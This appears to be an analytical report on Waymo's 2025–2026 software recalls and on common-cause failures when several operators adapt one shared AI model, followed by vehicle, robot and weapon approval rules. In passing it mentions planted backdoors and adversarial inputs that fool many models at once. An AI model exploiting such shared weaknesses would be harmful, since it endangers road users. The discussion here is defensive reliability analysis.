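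Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it recalled 3,067 vehicles that had already received the repair. It knew of 12 police citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The violations continued. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 incidents by 5 December, and that the 20th citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the software. According to The Robot Report, the district wrote to Waymo that five incidents had happened after the company assured it of a fix, and asked it to stop running cars while buses were loading and unloading.

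An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how a repaired system can still fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", so the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

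On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA's notice withholds the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the repair helped, as the blog Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, though about ten weeks of that period fell in the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

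### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that the car might not be able to cross, and the car slowed but did not stop. It would have passed a test that checked only whether the system detects floodwater.

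The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles across both generations. The filing shows that Waymo treated the fault as common to both generations, but it describes only one event and does not give that car's generation, so it does not show that both had failed on the road.

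NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), recorded the restriction as an interim remedy and required the company to amend its report to describe the final remedy. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets despite the restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. HeadTopics reported in November that the company was still working on a technical fix.

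### Freeway construction zones

One Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

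On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The April measures dealt with ramp closures planned in advance, but these cars had entered from the next lane. A passenger told CBS News that in May his car sped up as it passed construction signs, and that police chased it.

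Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles, the only generation that could drive on freeways without a driver. It began installing new software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and finished the installation on 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that has entered a zone. Operators should update each car before returning it to freeways, but Waymo did not state whether it did this for every car.

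### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports these figures from the documents for recall 26E086. In the two incidents that drew the most attention, three cars entered an active construction site on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and on 6 November a car briefly used the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

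On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", including to construction workers. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that the ban would last until Waymo demonstrated effective corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too, but told CBS News it would keep testing there with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet of both generations, and at the end of the month it still had no repair.

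Waymo attributes these events to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and filed them as a new defect. The DMV instead treats them as the May problem recurring after a restriction and a repair. Both descriptions may be accurate, because one dangerous outcome can have several causes.

Waymo filed a second recall that day, 26E087, for the same 4,488 vehicles. It stemmed from a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this sequence from the filing. Waymo began installing the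 repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

### Detect, restrict, repair, test, widen

The five cases suggest a five-step procedure in which the operator detects the fault, restricts where and when the system drives, repairs the fault, tests the repair, and widens the operating area again. Testing and restriction each went wrong in two cases, and repair and widening each went wrong in one.

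| Fault | First event in the recall documents | First restriction | Repair on every vehicle | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None in the filing | 17 November 2025, after 56 days | Testing the August release, then testing the repair without the remote assistants |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in November | Restriction, because cars still entered flooded streets in May |
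| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | On or soon after 20 April | 29 June 2026, after 79 days | Widening in May, after measures that fitted only the Phoenix events |
| Officers' signals | 8 May 2026 | None reported | 6 November 2026, after 182 days | Repair, which took half a year |
| Closed lanes | 1 October 2026 or soon after | 11 November, by the regulator | None yet | Testing the June repair, then restricting too late |

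Detecting this kind of mistake is hard because the software doesn't register it as an error. When Waymos passed school buses, their software had calculated that they were getting out of the way. An operator therefore can't rely on the errors that the software reports. The operator can instead search all recordings for forbidden outcomes, such as a car moving while a stop arm was visible, or a car inside a closure on the road authority's list. These searches should run alongside the monitors derived from the safety case.

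Outsiders also see things that the operator doesn't. Waymo did find one school bus event of 22 September through its own monitoring, but the federal investigation began with a news report, and the school district supplied much of the count in Texas. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A city without such cameras would probably have reported fewer violations, even if the cars behaved identically. An operator that moves into a new city should give schools, police and road crews an easy way to report incidents, and should not treat a low count as a good sign until it knows who is reporting.

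**Restriction** gives the operator time to prepare a repair because it doesn't change the software. A map change that closes a road to the cars cannot alter how they drive on other roads, so it needs far less testing than an update. Waymo's flood restriction took less than a day. But restriction works only as well as the operator can predict where the hazard will be. Planned ramp closures are scheduled, and weather forecasts give some warning of floods, but an operator can't know in advance where a police car will begin to slow traffic. If the operator cannot predict the hazard, it has to close the whole type of road, as California did.

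Keeping vehicles off freeways exposes them to other risks. People drive more safely per mile on freeways than on city streets, and a trip that leaves the freeway passes more pedestrians and junctions. The restriction is justified when workers are standing in the closed lanes, but an operator should compare the two risks before making a broad restriction permanent.

In at least two of these cases, the repair changed the car's priorities. The school bus repair stops the car from putting the free movement of other vehicles above waiting for the bus. The construction repair gives cones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. Such changes can go too far. A car that avoids cones too eagerly may brake hard in front of a lorry, and one that waits too firmly may block an ambulance. Testers should look for the opposite mistake as carefully as for the original one.

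### Why a repair can pass its tests and still not end the fault

Waymo validated the school bus repair before installing it, and nothing in the record suggests that it did so carelessly. Most likely, it tested the cause the engineers had found. The January event had a different cause, a person's wrong answer, which a test of the driving software alone would not include. Something similar happened on the freeways, where cars drove past ramp signs in April, between cones in May, and into closed lanes in "unusual" ways in the autumn.

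Rerunning variants of a known failure, as Bug2Scenario does, is the right way to test whether a repair has removed a particular cause. Waymo's record suggests that operators also need a second set of scenes, in which the forbidden outcome stays the same and the cause varies. For closed lanes, these scenes would include signs, cones, a single police car, knocked-over barriers, and a remote assistant who gives bad advice. Engineers won't think of every cause, but they will cover more than those behind failures that have already been publicized.

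A second reason is that a small trial cannot detect a rare fault. Waymo counted 12 citations in the 50 days from 25 September to 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, so the rate was about 0.84 citations per million miles. If a repair has no effect at all, the chance of seeing no citation in the next *m* million miles is

$$P = e^{-0.84\,m}$$

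An operator might first install the repair on a tenth of the fleet for a week, or 0.2 million miles. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be an 85% chance that the old fault would not appear in that time. Staged installation is still worth doing because it would reveal a new fault that occurs often, but it gives almost no evidence that the old one has gone.

If the repair did nothing, the fleet would have only about a 3% chance of going two weeks without a citation once every car had it. Showing with 95% confidence that the repair had removed nine tenths of the problem would take about 36 million miles without a citation, or 18 weeks, and only school days would count. Waymo's installation took 12 days, so most of the evidence about the repair could come only after every car had it. Waymo's criteria for success aren't public. An operator should write down its own before installation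 starts, along with the number of new incidents that would make it restrict the cars again.

Identical copies also tend to fail together. According to the two freeway recalls, Waymo's cars entered closed ramps or lanes 24 times in 2026, and 18 of those events happened on four days, if the Burlingame incident is among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November. Cars that run the same software and meet the same cones will mostly make the same mistake. The first mistake should trigger an alert that closes that stretch of road to all the other cars within minutes, before an engineer reviews the recording.

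Clustering also weakens evidence of success. If cars pass through closures in groups of *g*, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then *n* passes are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 100 correct passes, made by ten cars at each of ten closures, with a correlation of 0.9. They are worth about 11 independent passes. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 3% to about 24%. To test a repair, an operator should count closures and not cars, and should look for closures of different kinds.

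**Widening** should follow the same logic. The June repair came from events in Phoenix and the Bay Area, but Waymo also drove on freeways in Los Angeles and Miami, where road crews may mark closures differently. Waymo has not published the order in which it resumed freeway driving in its cities. A cautious operator would reopen one city at a time with people behind the wheel, starting with a city that has many closures, and would add the next only after the cars had handled a set number of them. Paoletto describes a similar process for Waymo's expansion into new cities, with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. A return to freeways after a recall deserves much the same care, because the software has changed.

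### How quickly a repair reaches the fleet

Running one set of weights and code across the whole fleet also makes these faults repairable. Waymo put its school bus software on 3,067 vehicles in 12 days and its construction software on up to 3,871 in 13 days. Because it owns every car, it didn't have to notify owners or wait for appointments. When a carmaker recalls a mechanical part, owners have to visit a workshop, and some never do. With human drivers, a ticket for passing a school bus improves, at best, the driving of the person who receives it.

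Finding the cause and writing the repair took much longer than installing it. Waymo needed 44 days from the first known school bus event to the start of installation, 66 days for construction zones and about four months for officers' hand signals. An operator that expects to correct faults over the air should plan for weeks or months of restricted service and check that it could stay in business that long without, for example, freeway trips.

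Central updates can also spread a fault. The school bus fault appeared in a routine release that reached most of the fleet in about a month, and children in two cities encountered it within weeks. Keeping the previous version ready to reinstall is sensible, though reinstalling it also brings back the faults that the newer version had fixed.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's strongest argument is its overall safety record. Rivers writes that the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes for its cars than for human drivers. HeadTopics gives the same percentage for crashes that cause serious injury. In The Robot Report, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%. All of these figures come from Waymo.

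Independent data support this but are less precise. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road. Raw counts can mislead. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the trucking magazine Land Line, noted that Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles in California up to 19 November. This mostly reflects how much of the state's driverless driving Waymo does. Without mileage or any record of who was at fault, the count cannot show whether Waymo is safer than its rivals.

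The size of Waymo's safety advantage is more open to dispute than its existence. The estimate depends on which human drivers Waymo chooses for comparison, who should be driving on the same kinds of roads at the same times. It is also imprecise because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same miles and Waymo had 2, the estimated reduction would be 95%, but chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Even an 82% reduction would be a large gain in safety.

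A low crash rate does not settle whether the cars should be on freeways. All 11 closed-lane incidents ended without a collision, so the crash statistics do not show that cars had driven into places where people were working on foot. Human drivers also enter work zones and pass school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often they pass buses before it decided on the December recall, but the filing does not include that comparison. If Waymo published it, along with the number of school buses its cars had met, outsiders could judge whether the repaired cars are worse than people at this task or just more closely watched.

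The DMV's order fits the evidence fairly well. It left Waymo's cars on California's surface streets, where the company's crash record is strongest, and removed them from the roads where the same dangerous outcome had recurred after a repair. NHTSA is separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. HeadTopics reported that her injuries were minor. That investigation may show whether the surface streets also need a restriction around school opening and closing times.

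## Failures that several operators share

Waymo could restrict and repair every car in its recalls because it owned them all. If five competing companies adapted one base model, the same fault could be in five fleets, and each company would see only its own share of the incidents.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail from one shared cause. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, divide such a failure into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others were open to the same failure. For example, if a supplier had no recordings of level crossings with a broken barrier and five companies adapted its model, the missing recordings would be the root cause and the shared weights would be the coupling factor. Companies can also be coupled without sharing a model, such as by buying the same laser scanner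 or relying on the same list of road closures.

Shared failures don't have to happen at the same moment. Rausand's example is a group of gas detectors in a damp room, which may fail a long time apart. Similarly, five fleets might reach their first broken barrier in different months. In a cascading failure, by contrast, one item's failure overloads the next, as when one taxi service stops and its passengers overwhelm a rival.

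A shared fault adds to the number of incidents and can also defeat safeguards that rely on operators failing differently. A city that suspends one robotaxi company may expect another to carry the first company's passengers, but this won't work if the same snowfall stops both. A company may also check its model against a rival's by having people review the scenes where the two disagree. If both models make the same mistake, they agree, so reviewers don't see the scene.

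### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers commonly estimate shared failures by splitting an item's failure rate λ into a part from its own causes, λ_I, and a part from shared causes, λ_c. The beta factor is the shared part as a fraction of the whole:

$$\lambda = \lambda_I + \lambda_c, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}$$

If two operators each fail in a share *p* of situations, they both fail in approximately

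$$P(\text{both}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

Suppose two operators each fail in 1% of situations. If their failures are independent, both fail in one situation in 10,000. If half of each operator's failures come from the shared model, both fail in about one in 200, which is about 50 times as often. Neither operator would notice the difference in its own records, because its own failure rate is 1% in both cases.

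β is also roughly the chance that the second operator fails in a situation where the first one has failed. With independent models that chance is 1%, and with the shared model it is about 50%. An incident at one company is therefore a strong warning to every other company that uses the same base model, if they hear about it.

The 50% is only an illustration. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. According to Rausand, the checklist gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers in a safety system and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators. Even at 10%, the two operators would fail together about 11 times as often as independent ones. Two companies running nearly the same weights are probably more closely coupled than the equipment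 the checklist was written for. Engineers have begun to adapt the model to software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) does this for digital control systems.

The model assumes that a shared cause disables every item at once, so it fits badly if only four of ten operators share a base model. It can also make a repair look harmful. If the supplier removes half of the shared faults, each operator's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.75%, and β falls from a half to a third. An analyst who updates β but leaves the total at 1% will calculate that independent failures rose from 0.5% to 0.67%, although they stayed at 0.5%.

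### Separately written programs that fail together

Programs written separately for the same task can still fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the idea that several teams could write the same program separately and correct individual errors by taking a majority vote among the versions. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random ones.

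The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Studying at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

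Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

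Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers gave the same specification to 23 models, running in five coding tools, and asked each model for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them.

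Using a different tool did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same tests, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different tools. An operator that picks a second supplier only because it is a different company may therefore get much less independence than it expects.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of that first average. The other 47 failed about 173 times on average, so voting improved much less on a typical program. No group of three failed more than 419 times, which suggests that voting removes the errors of a single bad program but not the mistakes that two of the three share.

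Separate developers make the same mistakes partly because some situations are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee. If *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are two systems' chances of failing in situation *x*, then on average

$$P(\text{both}) = E[a]\,E[b] + \text{Cov}(a, b)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive when both systems find the same situations hard. Suppose two separately built cars never fail in 95% of scenes, but each fails in 20% of the rest, such as scenes with low sun on a wet road. Each car fails in 1% of scenes overall, and both fail in 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2%. This is twenty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent, although the cars have no component in common.

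### Shared weaknesses in learned models

Learned models share training data as well as difficult situations. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 1 when they always fail together and 0 when their failures are unrelated. For two models that each fail with probability *p*,

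$$P(\text{both}) = \rho\, p(1-p) + p^2$$

so ρ plays almost the same role as β. On pictures of handwritten letters, two networks that learned from the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Separate training images lowered it to 0.58, while a different network design made almost no difference.

The separately trained networks were also less accurate, at 89.7% instead of 91.2%. By the formula, both networks fail on about 6.5% of the letters either way. On a set of small colour photographs, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.66 and accuracy from 72% to 66%, so the share of pictures that both networks got wrong rose from about 22% to 26%. Lower correlation is therefore worth having only if the loss of accuracy is small. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero, but it again made the individual networks worse.

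*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) measures how many different deliberately altered inputs it takes to break every model in a group. Breaking eight language models from five developers took 5.4 inputs on average. After all eight were trained on answers from one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, the number fell to 4.1, and after further training on a second teacher's answers it fell to 3.8. For a less varied group of six models, the number fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

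In a group of ten small models, this measure of shared resistance fell by 15%, while individual resistance fell by only 5%. Testing each model separately would have missed most of the change. If companies distil their driving models from one teacher, a single altered road sign could fool more of their cars, though the study did not test driving models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. It says that reliance on a few general-purpose models across health care, finance and other fields creates "single points of failure", and that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities too. Ghanem makes a related point about standards for independent checking. Two organisations can formally count as independent because they have separate staff, managers and budgets, yet use versions of one model and have the same blind spots.

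Very little of this evidence comes from physical machines. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, and Waymo's recalls involved many cars but only one company. The measurements above come from short programs, language models and small images, so applying them to competing fleets is an inference. The inference is strong for companies that run the same weights, because fine-tuning often leaves faults in place, and weaker for companies that only have similar training data.

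A neutral laboratory could measure shared failures, rather than infer them, by running two operators' models on the same scenes. A ratio that Ghanem proposes for software would work here too. It divides the observed number of joint failures by the number expected if the models failed independently. If each model fails in 100 of 10,000 scenes, the expected number is one, so 50 joint failures would give a ratio of 50.

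### Remedies and their costs

**A second system with a different origin** is the most direct remedy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes separate camera, radar and laser systems, and treats a situation as safe only if at least two of the three agree. The paper argues that the sensors fail in different ways. Bad weather affects cameras much more than radar, and metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lasers, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lasers report ones that are not there.

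An independent channel needs its own processing as well as its own sensor. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that most cars merge all their sensor data into one picture, which gives overlapping views but no independent channel. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software can freeze or delay data before it is merged, so every later step receives the same bad input.

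Each operator's second system should also differ from its competitor's. Suppose the two operators that share a model both fail in 0.5% of situations, and each adds a radar brake that catches nine of every ten failures. If the two brakes fail independently, both cars now fail in about 0.005% of situations. If the companies bought the same brake and it misses the same objects, both cars fail in 0.05% of situations, ten times as often.

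Running several detectors requires extra sensors and computing power, and it can cause more false alarms. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares ways to combine several detectors on a simulated car. A car that accepts every object reported by at least one detector will miss fewer objects but brake unnecessarily more often. Requiring all the detectors to agree has the opposite effect, and no voting rule can recover an object that every detector missed.

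Proving that two systems fail independently also takes a very large amount of data. Suppose each fails in one scene out of 10,000, so that independent systems would both fail in one out of 100 million. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, which here means roughly 300 million scenes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs. Engineers have to use the design to argue that the systems are independent, for instance because radar doesn't use light, and then test for failures that could show the argument is wrong.

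**Different training data** costs money to collect and can reduce accuracy, as the letter experiment showed. It makes most sense for a small checking model, which only has to notice obstacles. Using different data for the whole driving model would lose much of the benefit of sharing.

With **staggered updates**, an operator that installs an update a month after another can skip a bad version, but it also keeps the faults the update was meant to repair for another month. Suppose an update has a one in 50 chance of containing a fault that causes 10 incidents a day, which is an expected 0.2 a day. Waiting makes sense if the update removes faults that cause 0.05 incidents a day, but not if it removes faults that cause one a day. The delay also has to be long enough for someone to discover the new fault, which took about a month with Waymo's school bus fault.

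**Fallback rules that do not use the model** can be simple, such as braking for any solid object within stopping distance or staying off roads that the authorities have closed. These rules are crude and will cause some needless stops. They also need a safe state to fall back to. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area that turn red if two separately written programs disagree. This works because trains can wait, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. If every company adopts the same rule for heavy rain, one storm could also stop every fleet at once and block the streets for ambulances, so it would be better for cars to pull off the road before stopping.

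**Sharing reports of rare failures** is probably the cheapest remedy for companies with a common base model, since one company's incident is a strong warning to the others. In 2021 Hesse and Peylo proposed a platform for this in *Potentials for cross-industry fleet learning*, on behalf of a German expert group. A neutral institution would collect scenes that a vehicle had failed to handle, and companies would pay a small fee to upload their models and test them on those scenes. The platform would need common data formats, and it could not test models that run only on special hardware.

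Companies would have to show rivals where their cars fail, and few will want to. Less obviously, the models will probably become more alike if every company retrains on the same scenes with the same labels, and a wrong label would then affect all of them. Using the shared scenes mainly for tests avoids most of this second problem.

### When one better model does less harm

When total harm is simply the sum of the harm from each failure, a shared model is the safer choice if it fails less often than the models operators would build for themselves. Suppose two operators share a model that fails in 1% of situations, while their own separate models would each fail in 2%. Over 10,000 situations per operator, the shared model fails 200 times in total and the separate ones 400 times. Correlation between the operators' failures doesn't change these totals.

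It does matter if a joint failure is worse than two separate ones. Let one operator's failure do one unit of harm, and let a joint failure do *M* units on top of the two. The expected harm per situation is then

$$H = 2p + M \cdot P(\text{both})$$

With β at one half, the shared model gives 0.02 + 0.005*M*. The table shows how large *M* must be before separate models do less harm, first for independent failures and then for failures with a correlation of 0.2.

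| Failure rate of each separate model | Break-even *M*, independent failures | Break-even *M*, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 28 |
| 5% | 32 | Shared model always better |

If separate models are almost as good as the shared one, they are the better choice even when a joint failure does only modest extra harm. If they fail twice as often, they are better only when that extra harm is several times the harm of a single failure. If they also tend to fail in the same hard situations, as the software experiments suggest they will, there is almost no reason to prefer them.

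For ordinary road crashes, *M* is close to zero, because two crashes by different companies' cars are about twice as bad as one. A better shared model therefore saves lives even though its failures are correlated. *M* is much larger where operators are meant to back each other up, as with two drone services that carry blood to one hospital or two air-defence systems that cover one city. An enemy who finds a shared weakness, or has planted a backdoor, can also deliberately cause joint failures, so a calculation based on random situations no longer applies.

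The same trade-off appears when regulators ground a fleet. Suppose a shared model has a 5% chance each year of a fault that grounds all ten operators in a country, while separate models each have a 10% chance of a fault that grounds only their own operator. The shared model grounds fewer operators on average, 0.5 a year compared with 1.0, but about once in 20 years it leaves the country with no service, which would almost never happen with ten separate models. A city that still has buses and taxis can accept that risk, but one that closed its bus routes because robotaxis replaced them probably shouldn't.

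Two operators can share a model but use different radar brakes. They then fail together in about 0.005% of situations, compared with 0.04% for two operators whose independent models each fail in 2% of situations and have no radar brake. Sharing a model and using different brakes is usually the better choice where the danger is hitting something. The brakes don't help when a car drives past a stopped school bus, because the road ahead is clear and the radar detects nothing to brake for.

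## Who must approve, report and pay

An operator that adapts a shared model may need a regulator's permission to use it, must usually report dangerous faults, and may have to pay if the machine hurts someone. Most of the rules apply to the finished vehicle, robot or weapon and not to the model inside it, so the duties fall mainly on whoever builds or runs the machine, even when the fault began with the model's supplier.

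### Approving a changed vehicle

The United States has no federal approval step for a new driving model. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, so a truckmaker can retrain a model or move it to a new truck without asking NHTSA first. NHTSA acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. States can be stricter, as California was with Waymo. From model year 2027, the Commerce Department's Connected Vehicle Rule bans covered software linked to China or Russia, according to a guide for carmakers in the National Law Review, a legal news site. The rule could prevent an operator from selling a Chinese driving model in an American car, however well the operator had adapted it.

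Europe, Japan and many other countries require approval before a vehicle is sold, and they base much of it on UN regulations. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. A carmaker must work out whether each update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, return to the authority before release. It must also track software versions, check that an update suits the vehicle's hardware, and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle safe. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, one paper on AI in vehicles applies this to learned models and treats retraining as creating a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation and assessment as well as a controlled update. Under that reading, an operator that fine-tunes every month would have to repeat these steps every month.

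A second regulation, which the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted on 24 June 2026, will cover automated driving itself. Its main demand, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), is that the system be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show this with a safety case, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. According to the forum's session notes, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely on these duties more than on fixed tests with a pass mark. This approach suits learned models, since a developer could train a model to pass a fixed test. But a carmaker that bought its model will struggle to write the safety case without the supplier's help.

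The new regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) records that the text arrived on 28 July and counts as adopted unless countries object within six months of the notice, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The United States is outside this approval system. It takes part in a parallel agreement, but the matching text there does not bind American companies until NHTSA makes it a federal rule.

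The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's approval route for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The approval is tied to an operational design domain, so a company that moves its robotaxis from Hamburg to Naples has to check whether the new streets, weather and speeds fall within the approved conditions, and ask for an extension if they do not. It also needs any permission the local authorities require, because EU countries still control traffic and local transport services.

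Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties permission to location even more directly. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel legally, and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, in specified locations and circumstances. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives, and a company that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board needs its own licence. Where one company supplied the model and another built the car, they must decide which of them takes the role of authorised entity. The government can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and giving it false safety information or withholding information is a crime. Ministers planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

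### The EU AI Act and modified robots

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the clearest rule on adapting somebody else's system. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, and takes on all of a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies one, puts its own name on one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects either compliance with the Act or the system's intended purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must still supply information and technical access unless it had ruled out high-risk uses.

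Article 25 has a limited effect on autonomous systems. The Act leaves most requirements for cars and civil drones to their own approval laws, and it excludes purely military systems. Article 25 applies most directly to robots, for instance when a learned model keeps a robot arm from hitting people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products, so operators should check the current text before planning around it.

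The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, can also affect robot operators. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard, or raises a risk, that calls for new protective measures. Fine-tuning a warehouse arm's policy to work twice as fast beside people might well count, but teaching the arm to pick up a new kind of box probably wouldn't.

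### Testing a changed weapon

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. A modified version needs both approvals again if changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

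Moving a shared model could meet several of these conditions at once. If the officials approved a drone that targets tanks in a desert, using the same weights in a drone that targets supply trucks in wet woodland would almost certainly require a new review. Targeting a new type of tank in the same desert might not require one. The directive sets no numerical threshold, such as a fall in the detection rate, so much depends on how broadly the officials worded the first approval.

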